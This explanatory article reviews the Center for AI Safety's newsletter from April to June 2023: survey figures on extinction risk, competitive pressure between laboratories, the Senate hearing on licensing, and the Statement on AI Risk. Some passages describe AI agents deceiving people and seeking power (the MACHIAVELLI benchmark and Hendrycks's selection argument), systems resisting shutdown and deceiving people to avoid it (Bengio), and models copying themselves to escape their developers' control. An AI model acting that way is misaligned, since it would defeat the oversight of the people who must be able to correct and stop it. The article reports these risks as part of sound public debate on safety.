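# The AI Safety Newsletter's launch and first three months, April to June 2023

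## Why the newsletter began and how it was written

The AI Safety Newsletter is a free email publication about progress in artificial intelligence and its possible dangers. It is published by the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit in San Francisco. CAIS sent the first issue on 10 April 2023 and the twelfth on 27 June. In those eleven weeks, the US Senate held a hearing on AI regulation, the European Union debated its AI Act, and CAIS published a one-sentence statement on the risk of human extinction. The twelve issues show how CAIS explained these events to readers without technical training and what it wanted them to conclude.

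A large language model is a program that learns from a very large amount of text to predict the next word, and can answer questions, summarise documents or write computer code. OpenAI, a San Francisco company, released ChatGPT, a chat interface to such a model, in November 2022, and a stronger model, GPT-4, on 14 March 2023. Eight days later the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks from technology, published an open letter (the "pause letter") asking all AI laboratories to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two colleagues, who study the harm that AI systems already do, objected within days that the letter focused on hypothetical dangers instead. No pause followed, and that September the organisers wrote in the Future of Life Institute's *Our Pause Letter,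 Six Months Later* that the "arms race" between AI companies had only intensified.

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) was a small part of this scene, and its director, Hendrycks, came from academic machine learning. In *ML Safety*, the notice for a talk, he mentioned that he had recently completed a doctorate at UC Berkeley and had helped create GELU, a mathematical function used in the neural networks of many language models. According to the podcast notes for the *AI Safety Newsletter*, CAIS's mission is to reduce "societal-scale risks" from AI. It does safety research, helps to train more safety researchers and argues for safety standards.

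### Two newsletters for two audiences

CAIS already had the ML Safety Newsletter (ML for machine learning), which Dan Hendrycks had started as a monthly digest of experimental work for other researchers. A reader who did not know the field would have got little from one item in *MLSN #1*, about an image classifier whose accuracy on a set of cartoons and origami rose from 33.0% to 44.8% after its designers added "discrete tokens" to the input.

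The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) told subscribers to its older newsletter about the new one on 11 April 2023, in *MLSN #9*. It described the new newsletter as "more frequent", wider in scope than technical papers and "written for a broader audience". This was about as close as CAIS came to a founding statement, since issue 1 opens with a greeting and goes straight to the news. *Newsletter for Alignment Research*, an earlier post on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site, had pointed out that AI safety had no newsletter for week-by-week events, but the newsletter it announced was devoted mainly to research. CAIS was more open about its hopes in issue 2, on 18 April, which collected safety arguments that had reached newspapers and television. It hoped that public awareness would bring more research, limits on competition and "regulations with teeth".

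The two publications sometimes covered the same work, but in different styles. Both described MACHIAVELLI, a test that measures how far AI agents lie and seek power while playing text-based games. CAIS explained to researchers how millions of annotations had made power-seeking measurable, and recommended work on the trade-off between reward and good conduct. A week later, it summarized the paper for general readers in a few sentences, saying that language models in these games often behave deceptively, much as models that learn from human writing may pick up toxic language.

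Nearly every issue opens with the same greeting, which ends "No technical background required." Two or three stories follow, each with an explanation. Their paragraphs tend to start with a short sentence that states the conclusion ("The American public is worried"), so a hurried reader can follow the argument by reading only those sentences. Issue 1 has no list of links, but the format had settled by June. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #9* has three stories followed by ten one-line items, including one about a faked broadcast of Vladimir Putin and one about copywriters losing work to ChatGPT.

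CAIS kept closely to a weekly schedule. The EA Forum page for the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter* (2023) has posts on 10, 18 and 25 April and every Tuesday from 2 May to 6 June, though issues 10 and 11 are missing from that series. Copies also went up on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers post, and narrated versions came later. The forum credits list user names. Issue 1 credits only Akash, but it was posted as a link, so the credit may mean only that Akash posted it. Issues 2 and 3 credit Oliver Z, Dan H (Hendrycks), Akash and aogara. CAIS's own account is listed first from issue 4, and by issue 9 the only other names are Dan H and aogara.

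### Issue 1: public worry, plugins and jobs

The lead story of the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #1* makes its case by collecting evidence of concern about AI, first from the public and then from researchers. In a YouGov poll, 46% of Americans were concerned that AI would cause "the end of the human race on Earth", with no significant difference between the parties or between men and women. In a Monmouth University poll, 55% supported a federal agency that would govern AI as the Food and Drug Administration governs medicines. In a survey of researchers, 48% reportedly put the chance of human extinction or something similarly bad at 10% or higher. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the pioneers of the technique behind modern AI, thought it "not inconceivable" that AI could wipe out humanity.

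The last group is the people building the systems. Sam Altman of OpenAI described the bad case as "lights out for all of us". Demis Hassabis of DeepMind compared some colleagues to experimenters who do not realise they are holding dangerous material. Anthropic, a rival laboratory, had written that nobody yet knew how to make very powerful systems reliably safe. CAIS concludes that all three groups are worried and adds, "Many are calling for regulation."

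The first half of that conclusion follows from the quotations, but the second half has much less support. The Monmouth poll is the only source CAIS cites in the story that is about regulation. Hinton, Altman, Hassabis and Anthropic express fear or caution in the passages quoted, but none of them asks for a law. A reader could also easily mistake the 46% who are concerned about extinction for people who expect it, which is a stronger view.

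The second story is about plugins, which let ChatGPT browse the web, run code and operate other software such as Gmail. Until then, language models had mostly produced text that a person had to act on, but plugins let the model act directly. Users already knew how to get around GPT-4's refusals with jailbreak prompts, and CAIS added that less careful developers could connect their own models to the same infrastructure. Plugins also went against some researchers' proposal to keep advanced AI in a "box" that could output only written text.

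On jobs, CAIS summarised the paper *GPTs are GPTs*, which estimated that 80% of American workers could use language models for at least a tenth of their tasks. Educated, well-paid workers were the most exposed, and adding tools such as plugins raised the share of exposed jobs from 14% to 46%. CAIS told readers that these numbers describe technical potential and that the paper does not address whether employers will or should use the technology.

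### The 48% figure

The survey in issue 1 came from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, that studies the future of AI. In the summer of 2022 it wrote to about 4,271 people who had published at two leading machine learning conferences, and 738 (17%) replied. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) reports that 48% did give a chance of at least 10%, but they were answering a different question from the one CAIS quoted.

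The 48% comes from a question in which respondents assumed that machines would one day do every task better and more cheaply than people, and divided 100 percentage points among five long-run outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The wording in issue 1, about extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", comes from a follow-up question given to only some of the respondents. A third question concerned the same catastrophe as a result of human failure to control AI. Sundin gives the number of answers to each question in *No, 50% of AI researchers don't believe there is a 10% risk*, a May 2023 article attacking the popular use of the survey.

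| What the question asked about | Answers | Median | Gave 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Extremely bad" long-run outcome, assuming human-level AI | 559 | 5% | 48% |
| Extinction or disempowerment from AI advances | 149 | 5% | at most half |
| The same, from human inability to control AI | 162 | 10% | 50% |

So CAIS attached the right number to the wrong question. The mistake probably changed little, because with a median of 5%, almost half of the second group could still have answered 10% or more. It was more serious that Issue 1 gave the 48% but left out another 25% of respondents, who had put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at zero. Grace (2022) reported both figures when announcing the results for AI Impacts.

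Sundin's larger complaint was that public figures such as Tristan Harris and Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute, were by then telling audiences that half of all AI researchers saw a 10% risk of extinction. Sundin traced this claim to the third question and calculated that 162 people, or 4% of those invited, had answered it. For the question behind the 48% figure, the share was about 13%, which is still a small part of the field.

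Katja Grace, who has led the survey since 2016, answered this kind of criticism in AI Impacts' *FAQ* in October 2025. The counts are low because the organisers send most questions to a random fraction of respondents, not because people skipped the question, so a small group can still represent everyone who took part. As for the people who never replied, Grace pointed out that the invitations do not mention risk, and that in the 2023 round respondents who had hardly thought about smarter-than-human machines gave the same median, 5%, as everyone else.

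That later round is also the best check on the number. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports that between 38% and 51% of 2,778 researchers, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticized the method in January 2024, and RAI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reached the opposite conclusion from a separate survey.

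CAIS summed up its figure with a quotation from an NBC interview that compares the risk to boarding an airplane when half of its engineers see a 10% chance of a crash that kills everyone. Sundin replied that there is no airplane. Nobody in 2023 knew how to build the superintelligent system that people feared, so asking researchers about it was like asking the Wright brothers how safe a jumbo jet would be. This criticism of the comparison seems right. Engineers can test an aircraft and study the record of earlier ones, whereas the survey collected guesses about a machine that did not exist from conference authors, most of whom were not building the leading models. Grace also calls the answers rough estimates. They do show that some people in the field are worried, which was enough for CAIS's point.

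Well-known individuals later gave estimates of similar size. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported that by September 2026 Hinton had moved from "not inconceivable" to an estimate of 10% to 20%, and that Evan Hubinger of Anthropic had put the odds of extinction within a decade above 10%.

### Competitive pressure

In all the early issues, CAIS said that AI laboratories kept releasing products despite their leaders' worries because of competitive pressure, meaning rivalry that pushes developers to release systems before they are safe. The example in issue 1 was plugins. About a week after OpenAI announced them, Anthropic connected its own model to Zapier, a service through which the model could take actions in more than 5,000 applications. CAIS thought it "likely" that OpenAI's move had put pressure on Anthropic. Jan Leike, who led the OpenAI team working on keeping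 AI under human control, had warned against a scramble to build language models into everything only days before OpenAI did something very similar with its plugins.

Issue 3, published on 25 April, extended this argument and surveyed proposals for regulation. Former OpenAI employees had founded Anthropic out of concern that OpenAI was putting products ahead of safety. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) reported that the news site TechCrunch had obtained a fundraising document in which Anthropic planned to spend a billion dollars over 18 months on a model "10 times more capable" than the best then available. Elon Musk was apparently starting a company to compete with OpenAI. Google was merging its two AI laboratories, Google Brain and DeepMind, into Google DeepMind, and said it wanted to move "faster". CAIS concluded from these events that, because safety takes money and time, even a developer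 that cares about it will find it hard to put safety first while others do not.

This is a plausible account of incentives, but the evidence is mostly timing. We can't infer that one announcement caused the other because they came a week apart, since Anthropic may already have been preparing its Zapier connection. Fundraising documents are also written to impress investors. CAIS qualified some of its inferences with words like "likely", but stated without qualification that competition had changed Anthropic's direction.

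By June the writers had a more careful version. In issue 9 they presented AI development as a collective action problem, like overfishing, in which everyone does worse because each party follows its own interest. They also used an analogy from a TIME article by Katja Grace, the survey's organiser, in which people stand on a frozen lake with treasure on the far shore, and anyone who sprints for it may break the ice under everybody, including themselves. The two analogies lead to different policies. Someone who overfishes gains by taking more whatever the others do, so only an agreement or a law will help, whereas a selfish person on thin ice already has good reason to walk slowly and mainly needs to notice the ice. CAIS used both, calling some of the pressure "imaginary" and some of it unavoidable.

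### "Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans"

In issue 2, CAIS introduced Hendrycks's paper *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* by reprinting the whole abstract. Hendrycks argues that competition will weaken the effect of safety measures, so that selection, more than anyone's intentions, decides which AI systems survive and spread. He also argues that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour. It can produce cooperation too, as in ants, but he argues that AI development is unlike such cases. The outcome would be many AI agents that take over human roles, deceive people and gain power, without any single machine trying to seize control. To counter this, Hendrycks proposes designing the agents' motivations carefully, constraining what they can do, and building institutions that reward cooperation.

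Why should a biological theory apply to software at all? In issue 9 CAIS relied on the evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin, for whom natural selection operates wherever three conditions hold:

1. There is a population whose members differ from one another.
2. One generation passes its characteristics on to the next.
3. The fittest variants spread more successfully than the rest.

Its example is the software that chooses which posts people see on social media. Early versions may have shown posts in the order they appeared. Companies tried variants, kept those that held users' attention and built the next versions from them, and the products became more addictive over time.

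In *The Selfish Machine?* (2024), a paper in *Philosophical Studies*, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich contested the argument. They accept that AI development can meet a minimal definition of natural selection. But they argue that people with foresight do the selecting, which makes the process more like the domestication of animals, and that breeders can select for docility. In their view, selfish traits need not win even in a ruthless market. They do agree with Hendrycks that AI systems that "go feral", reproducing and competing without human supervision, could be a grave danger.

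Hendrycks's first step in effect answers this, because a company that must keep up with its rivals is not free to breed for docility if docile systems earn less. The social media example only partly supports that answer. Competition did lead companies to select a trait that was bad for users, but the trait served the companies, and the software did not develop an interest in its own survival. Whether AI agents would develop one depends on how much of the selection people hand over to them. None of this debate was available to the newsletter's readers in 2023. They read about the theory twice in two months, with no objections included, in a publication whose credited writers included the paper's author.

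### Later growth

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) published 28 issues of the *AI Safety Newsletter* in 2023 and then slowed down. Since July 2026 a new issue has appeared every second Tuesday. The archive reached issue 86 on 24 November 2026, with Laura Hiscott and Hendrycks as its named writers. The sign-up page advertised over 23,000 subscribers at the end of May 2026; in 2023 the Future of Life Institute had claimed more than 40,000 for its monthly newsletter. Donors fund the CAIS newsletter, which carries no advertising. *CAIS Publications* now includes it alongside the ML Safety Newsletter and AI Frontiers, a site where specialists debate AI policy.

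## Calls for regulation and the Senate hearing of 16 May

A law that binds every developer could reduce competitive pressure. CAIS discussed this idea in issue 3, on 25 April, and returned to it in most issues until the end of June. Over those two months, it went from listing other people's proposals to supporting one of them, licensing, which would require developers to get the government's permission to train or release a model above some threshold.

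### Early signs of regulation

In issue 3, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) compared AI with industries where a federal agency checks products before the public gets them. The Federal Aviation Administration approves aircraft designs, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) "tests new drugs". AI had no similar check, and developers were free to ignore the AI principles published by the White House and the National Institute of Standards and Technology. The description of the FDA is slightly wrong, because the manufacturer has to prove to the agency that a drug is safe. CAIS described this correctly a month later, and the burden of proof became central to its case for licensing.

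CAIS saw signs that enforceable rules were coming. Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader, was showing a draft framework to experts, and the Department of Commerce had asked for comments on "how to effectively regulate AI", though that description was too broad. The department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which ran the request, describes its subject as audits, assessments, certifications and other ways to create "earned trust" in AI systems, all of which a government can encourage without forbidding any model.

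China had gone further, with draft rules that would make developers carry out security assessments, protect users' data, prevent impersonation and accept legal responsibility for harm. Some opponents of safety measures argued that such measures would let China catch up, and CAIS replied that the Chinese rules were a chance for both sides to take precautions. But Senator Chris Coons said at the May hearing that China also wanted its AI to reinforce the core values of the Communist Party (Senate Judiciary Committee, *Oversight of A.I.*, 2024). Rules with that purpose are weak evidence that China would also agree to limit dangerous capabilities.

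Most American activity was still voluntary or narrow. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #4* mentioned a bipartisan bill to keep AI from launching nuclear weapons, and letters from Senator Mark Warner asking AI companies how they handled particular risks. On 4 May, Vice President Kamala Harris met the leaders of Microsoft, Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. *AI Safety Newsletter #5* called the meeting an important step, but "a bit like inviting oil companies to a discussion on climate change", since the companies could solve the problem but had incentives to ignore it.

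The White House then announced $140 million over five years for research institutes, guidelines for the government's own use of AI, and a public contest to find faults in the companies' models. CAIS suspected that most of the money would speed up AI without making it safer. Four federal agencies also promised to enforce existing laws, such as those against discrimination in finance and employment. CAIS cited a Carnegie Endowment report that described these agencies as the most likely source of quick action, but questioned their record and their authority over unforeseen harms. The main disagreement at the Senate hearing was over whether existing agencies were enough.

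### Bengio's proposed ban and nuclear inspections

On the day of the hearing, the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #6* presented a stricter proposal from Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher who had signed the pause letter. He wanted to ban "powerful autonomous AI systems that can act in the world unless proven safe". The argument is that a system with a goal will form subgoals. Staying switched on helps with almost any goal, so the system may resist being turned off and deceive people to prevent it. Such systems would also be more likely to spread, as in Hendrycks's argument about natural selection. Laboratory tests can't rule out the danger, because it is hard to predict how a complex learned system will behave in a new situation. Bengio therefore proposed building "AI scientists" that answer questions and take no actions.

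CAIS agreed that such tools are probably safer in principle than agents, but warned that people could still use the answers to make propaganda or weapons. They might also trust the system too much, like a man who died when his self-driving car crashed while he was playing a game on his phone. A question-answering system can also become an agent without any change to the model. ChatGPT's plugins had done this in March, and outside programmers then built Auto-GPT, which let a language model use the internet and write code with little supervision. A ban would have to cover this kind of added software too. Bengio testified before the same Senate subcommittee on 25 July (Hendrix 2023, *Transcript*).

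A national ban would not stop development abroad, so CAIS also summarized a paper on the lessons of nuclear arms control for AI treaties. Countries have declared their uranium stocks and let inspectors into sensitive sites, and there is no public record of a major violation that the strongest inspection systems missed. Secrecy does not always prevent inspection, since inspectors under the New START treaty of 2010 could count warheads under covers that hid their design. These systems took decades to develop, so CAIS recommended testing simple checks for AI soon.

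Advanced computer chips are the closest thing AI has to uranium, and only a few companies make them. Inspectors could count chips, but a finished model is a file that anyone who has it can copy. Meta's model LLaMA was public within a week after the company shared it with approved researchers, as CAIS had reported in issue 4. Inspections modelled on nuclear treaties would therefore work better for monitoring training than for tracking existing models.

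### What the three witnesses proposed

The hearing lasted almost three hours. Richard Blumenthal, the Democrat who chaired the subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law, opened it with a recording that sounded like him, then revealed that software had cloned his voice and ChatGPT had written the words. The witnesses were Sam Altman of OpenAI, Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a well-known critic of current AI, and Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer. Senator Dick Durbin said he could not recall large companies coming to the Senate to "plead with us to regulate them".

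Senator John Kennedy asked each of them for two or three specific rules. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's transcript, Altman proposed:

1. a licensing agency for projects "above a certain scale of capabilities", with the power to withdraw a licence;
2. safety tests that a model must pass before release, such as whether it can copy itself and escape from its developer's control;
3. audits by independent experts.

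The effect of this plan depends on the threshold. Altman thought the easiest one to set was the amount of computing power that goes into a model, though regulators would have to adjust it as algorithms became more efficient. He preferred a threshold based on capabilities, such as the ability to manipulate people's beliefs or to help create new biological agents. Before training starts, a company knows how much computing power it will use, but it may not learn what the model can do until afterwards, which is too late for a licence to train. Below the threshold, lighter rules would apply to start-ups, academic researchers and open-source developers, who publish their models for others to use and modify.

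Altman also told Senator Mazie Hirono that the licences were meant for systems approaching artificial general intelligence (AGI), not for "what these models are capable of today". AGI means AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental tasks, so GPT-4 might not have needed a licence. Altman (2023) made an even weaker request in his written *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, asking the government to consider "licensing or registration requirements". Registration could mean little more than telling the government that a model exists.

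Marcus focused on how many people a product would reach. Before releasing something to 100 million people, he said, a company should have to convince outside scientists that its benefits outweighed its harms, as drug companies do with the FDA. He also wanted a monitoring agency that could recall products after release, a cabinet-level organization for AI, and an international one. He had signed the pause letter, but told Senator Josh Hawley, the subcommittee's senior Republican, that his real concern was deployment. Altman rejected a pause of fixed length and wanted safety standards instead, adding that OpenAI had no plans to train GPT-5 in the next six months.

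In *Testimony of Christina Montgomery, Chief Privacy and Trust Officer, IBM* (2023), Montgomery called for rules on how people use AI. She compared AI to a wrench, which can help build a desk or an airplane; the rules for those products depend on how they are used and hardly at all on the wrench. A chatbot that recommends restaurants would face light rules, while a system that helps decide on credit or employment would face strict ones, including tests for bias.

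In an opinion article published in The Hill a week later, *Why a single AI regulator just won't work*, Montgomery gave her reasons for keeping existing regulators. She argued that the Federal Railroad Administration understands railroads and a new AI agency would not. Creating one would take years, she wrote, and it would have the same budget problems as existing agencies and overlap with their work. She wanted Congress to give every agency more AI expertise and to set up a central office that would advise them without regulating anyone.

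Hirono saw a weakness in Montgomery's plan. The same chatbot can write a joke or help with election fraud, so it is unclear how a law about uses would apply to the company that made it. The plan seems strongest where an agency already oversees a decision, such as a loan, and weakest for a general-purpose model before it has a particular use. Altman's position partly overlapped with Montgomery's. In a letter to the committee on 22 June, he wrote that many existing laws already applied to AI (Altman, 2023, *Questions for the Record*).

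### How issue 7 reported the hearing

In issue 7, on 23 May, the Center for AI Safety covered the hearing in a few paragraphs about a federal agency, licences above a threshold and international cooperation. It represented Altman and Marcus accurately. It quoted Montgomery as arguing that "existing regulatory authorities… have the ability to regulate in their respective domains". The ellipsis replaces the words "who have been clear that they". Montgomery was reporting what the agencies had said about their own powers, but without those words the claim reads as her own judgement.

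CAIS also left out Montgomery's concessions. When Senator Lindsey Graham asked whether AI tools should need a licence, she answered, "some of them, potentially, yes". She agreed with Coons that existing regulators lacked resources and legal powers, and with Senator Cory Booker that one could imagine the need for a specialized agency. These answers make the disagreement smaller than it looks in issue 7. But CAIS reported her conclusion correctly, since she told Graham she did not think the country should have an agency for the technology itself.

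Much of the hearing was about other subjects, including jobs, songwriters' copyright, children and whether people could sue AI companies. *Hawley Co-Chairs A.I. Judiciary Subcommittee Hearing* (2023), from Senator Josh Hawley's office, had election integrity and company liability in its headline. CAIS left both out of its account of the hearing, although the same issue of the newsletter had a separate story on AI and political persuasion. Leaving them out was reasonable for a newsletter about safety, but a reader would not have learned that lawsuits were a serious alternative to licensing.

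CAIS itself also argued for an agency. It pointed out that no federal body reviewed AI models before release, and claimed that letting companies choose their own standards had already led to harm, such as malware and scams with cloned voices. It quoted Montgomery and replied that AI experts and European lawmakers had rejected her approach for general-purpose systems. Some experts had rejected it, including CAIS's own director, but Montgomery had cited the EU's AI Act at the hearing as an example of what she wanted.

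CAIS's proposal is also a poor fit for the harms it listed. Scammers can clone voices with software far less powerful than GPT-4, and a licence required only for the most capable models would not cover that software. Marcus's review of widely used products, or better enforcement of existing law, would do more against these scams. The case for Altman's licences depends on dangers from future models, which CAIS mentioned only briefly.

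### Objections to licensing

Hawley doubted that a new agency would stay independent, because agencies "usually get captured by the interests that they're supposed to regulate". Marcus supported an agency but saw the same danger, and added that heavy rules might keep out small companies because only large ones could afford to comply. Altman also wanted to spare small companies, and said the pressure should fall on OpenAI, Google and the few others in the lead. He saw some benefit in having few companies at the frontier, because the government would have fewer to watch. Blumenthal warned that companies would "run circles around" regulators who lacked money and scientific expertise.

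The threshold answers the worry about small companies better than the worry about capture, but it helps small companies only until they are good enough to compete with the leaders. They would then need a licence that the leaders already have, from an agency used to dealing with the leaders.

Hawley's alternative was to let people who were harmed sue the developers. Marcus answered that a case can take a decade, and that the law has no good way to deal with false information produced on a massive scale. Hawley thought the threat of a lawsuit alone would be powerful. When Blumenthal suggested that Montgomery's idea of a duty of care fitted private lawsuits, she said "that's exactly right". But in *Responses to Questions for Christina Montgomery* on 5 June, Montgomery (2023) asked for enforcement by agencies "rather than through a private right of action", and for federal law to override state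 laws on the same concerns. IBM's proposal served the company's own interests, as Altman's may have served OpenAI's.

Altman said he did not want to slow down open-source work, though he admitted that a smaller model can also do great harm. CAIS told readers that start-ups and open projects would have more freedom under his plan, which is true only while they stay below the threshold. A developer can't recall a model once people have downloaded it, even if an agency withdraws the licence, so the agency might have to forbid publishing the most capable models at all. In the same issue, CAIS said that companies could not cut off criminals from open models, but it did not connect this with licensing. No open-source developer testified, though Stability AI, which publishes image models, sent a letter for the record.

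CAIS did not mention the danger of capture in issue 7, even though one of the two witnesses it relied on had raised it.

### The survey of laboratory practices

Issue 7 also reported that a survey had "polled 92 experts" about how AI laboratories should behave. The survey paper, *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023), reports that 51 of the 92 people invited responded (55.4%). CAIS was right that a majority supported 49 of the 50 proposals. But it wrote of "most AI experts", although the researchers had chosen people for their knowledge of AGI safety and governance and acknowledged that they had probably favoured people they knew. About half of the respondents worked at AI laboratories.

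CAIS also wrote that respondents "strongly agreed" with giving researchers access to a model before the wider public. The survey's scale ran from −2 for strong disagreement to 2 for strong agreement. Releasing models in stages scored an average of 1.3, which Schuett and colleagues describe as only somewhat agreeing.

The results give mixed support to licensing. Some 98% of respondents agreed that laboratories should assess risks before release and let outsiders audit their models, which is close to the testing part of Altman's plan. They were less keen on involving the government. Registering large training runs with a state body scored 1.1, and notifying one before releasing a powerful model scored 0.9, although both requirements are weaker than a licence. Laboratory staff gave notification 0.5 and academics gave it 1.5, but the groups were too small for the difference to be significant.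 Schuett and colleagues suspect that respondents were unsure which state body the registration question referred to.

### CAIS backs licensing

The Commerce Department's request contained 34 questions and had drawn more than 1,400 responses by the time the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #12* reviewed them on 27 June. CAIS selected what it considered "some of the most promising proposals" and said its own submission was among several that supported licensing. It did not say how many opposed licensing, so the selection doesn't show what respondents wanted overall.

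The argument for licensing was again about competitive pressure. If every leading developer had to meet the same conditions, none could gain an advantage by neglecting safety. Before training a frontier model, a company might have to protect it against theft, plan for accidents and review its own research for dangers. Afterwards it would have to show that the model was safe, as a drug company must do for a new drug. CAIS thought this requirement would give companies a reason to develop better tests. But drug trials measure effects that doctors know how to look for, and in 2023 nobody had a comparably reliable test for a language model. An agency might have applied the standard strictly and approved nothing, or accepted weak evidence so that it could approve something.

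CAIS said start-ups would probably be unaffected, because current proposals covered only a few systems, "such as OpenAI's GPT-4 and Google's PaLM". Including existing systems went further than Altman, who had told Hirono the licences were for future systems.

Anthropic had suggested that the government could rely on private auditors, which CAIS compared to the three big credit rating agencies. Those agencies gave top ratings to many of the mortgage investments that collapsed in the 2008 financial crisis, and were paid by the banks selling them. Private auditors of AI would need protection from the same conflict of interest. Anthropic also worried that companies might break antitrust law by cooperating on safety, and asked regulators to explain what was allowed.

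### What became of licensing

In the week of the hearing, Durbin told reporters that "it will be amazing if we do something", according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Threats Confront Eager Congress Grappling With Learning Curve*. Blumenthal and Hawley nevertheless published a joint framework that September. The Center for AI Safety's *The Landscape of US AI Legislation* explained that an independent body would license general-purpose AI and systems in high-risk uses, with strict conflict-of-interest rules to prevent regulatory capture. Companies would also be liable for harm, so the framework included both the licensing Altman wanted and the lawsuits Hawley wanted. Microsoft's president, Smith (2023), called it "a strong and positive step" in *Developing and Deploying AI Responsibly*, but Congress did not enact it.

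Altman later changed his position. In May 2025 he told the Senate Commerce Committee that requiring government approval to release powerful AI would be "disastrous" for America's lead.

The government began to control some releases anyway. A June 2026 executive order called for a "voluntary framework" to give the government access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before release, and said it created no licensing requirement. But on 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) calls this licensing in practice. The system lacks the clear threshold and independent audits that Altman described in 2023.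 In November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework.

Congress is considering several bills that would put a regulator in the Commerce Department. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model, much as Altman first proposed. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet*, none had become law by 4 December 2026.

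## The Statement on AI Risk and the case made for it in June

On 30 May 2023, two weeks after the Senate hearing, CAIS published the Statement on AI Risk, a single sentence of 22 words: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..." The signers included the heads of three companies building the most capable models. In June, CAIS used the newsletter to explain why the danger might be real.

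### How CAIS gathered the signatures

CAIS wrote the sentence and first showed it to a few well-known researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, who had just left Google to speak freely about AI's dangers. It then reached several leading laboratories, where some employees signed. More than 350 executives, researchers and engineers signed in total, according to *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023).

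Hendrycks told Roose that the statement was short so that people who disagreed about the exact dangers, or about what to do, could still sign it together. CAIS had not wanted "a very large menu of 30 potential interventions". The pause letter had shown that a specific demand could lose signatories. Leaders at OpenAI, Microsoft and Google did not sign that letter and rejected a voluntary pause, according to Cheddar's *Artificial intelligence raises risk of extinction experts warn*. Altman had complained that the letter lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause". Meyer (2023), in *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.’s dangers*, remarked that the 22-word statement hardly offered more nuance but dropped the call for a pause.

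The Center for AI Safety wrote on the page for its *Statement on AI Risk* that it also aimed to create "common knowledge" of how many experts took the most severe risks seriously. Something is common knowledge when people know it and know that the others know it too. A researcher who worries alone may keep quiet for fear of looking foolish, and Hendrycks thought that even people in the field wrongly believed there were only "a handful of doomers". A public list of names can correct that belief for everyone at once.

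The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists Hinton and Yoshua Bengio first among the signers, followed by Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, also signed, as did Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote the standard textbook on AI. Signers from outside computing included the Harvard law professor Laurence Tribe and the environmentalist Bill McKibben. McKibben told Meyer that the world had ignored climate warnings 35 years earlier but might still act in time on one of these problems.

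CAIS also noted in the release that "leaders from Meta have not signed". Hendrycks said CAIS had asked many Meta employees to sign, according to Insurance Journal's *Top AI CEOs, Experts Raise ‘Risk of Extinction’ From AI* (2023). Yann LeCun, who led Meta's AI research and had shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign. Elon Musk, who had signed the pause letter, did not sign either, though CAIS had invited him to.

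### CAIS reports on its own campaign

The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #8* came out on the same day as the statement and does not mention it. CAIS opened the issue with Bengio's case that AI agents could go rogue, then summarised a Google DeepMind paper on testing models for extreme risks. Under the paper's proposal, developers would test whether someone could use a model to do great harm, for example by building weapons, and whether the model might do harm on its own. They would release it gradually, and only if the tests showed it was safe.

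At least one news outlet, the German broadcaster DW, used issue 8 to explain the statement. In *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), DW observed that the statement did not describe the risks, their severity or who should reduce them, and summarized the issue to provide the missing explanation. Readers of that article could connect the issue with the statement, but subscribers who read only the newsletter had to wait a week to hear about the statement.

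The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) made the Statement on AI Risk the lead story of issue 9, on 6 June. CAIS disclosed in the first sentence that it had written the statement, but much of what followed was publicity, and it quoted no critics. It reused a long passage from its press release almost word for word, including the claim that a "historic coalition" was "establishing" extinction risk as one of the world's most important problems. Signatures can establish only that the signers believe this, not that they are right.

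The story also named none of the signers, even the best-known. Its headline was about "Top Scientists", and CAIS stressed the range of their professions and countries, from philosophers to nuclear scientists and from Brazil to South Korea. It did not mention that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had signed, although two of those three appear in the first sentence of the press release. Readers therefore could not learn from issue 9 why some people suspected the statement of serving the companies.

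CAIS cited several signs that governments were listening. It reported that Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister, had shared the statement and written, "The government is looking very carefully at this." It added that Sunak had told AI companies to put guardrails in place, and that a new White House research plan called for work on the "existential risk" from artificial general intelligence. Only Sunak's message responded to the statement. CAIS had already linked to news of his meeting with AI companies and the White House plan in issue 8. Issue 10 had stronger evidence of British interest, because the UK had by then announced the first major global summit on AI and $100 million for a task force. The task force had two goals, to do safety research and to make Britain more competitive in building advanced AI.

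### Objections and the reply of 5 June

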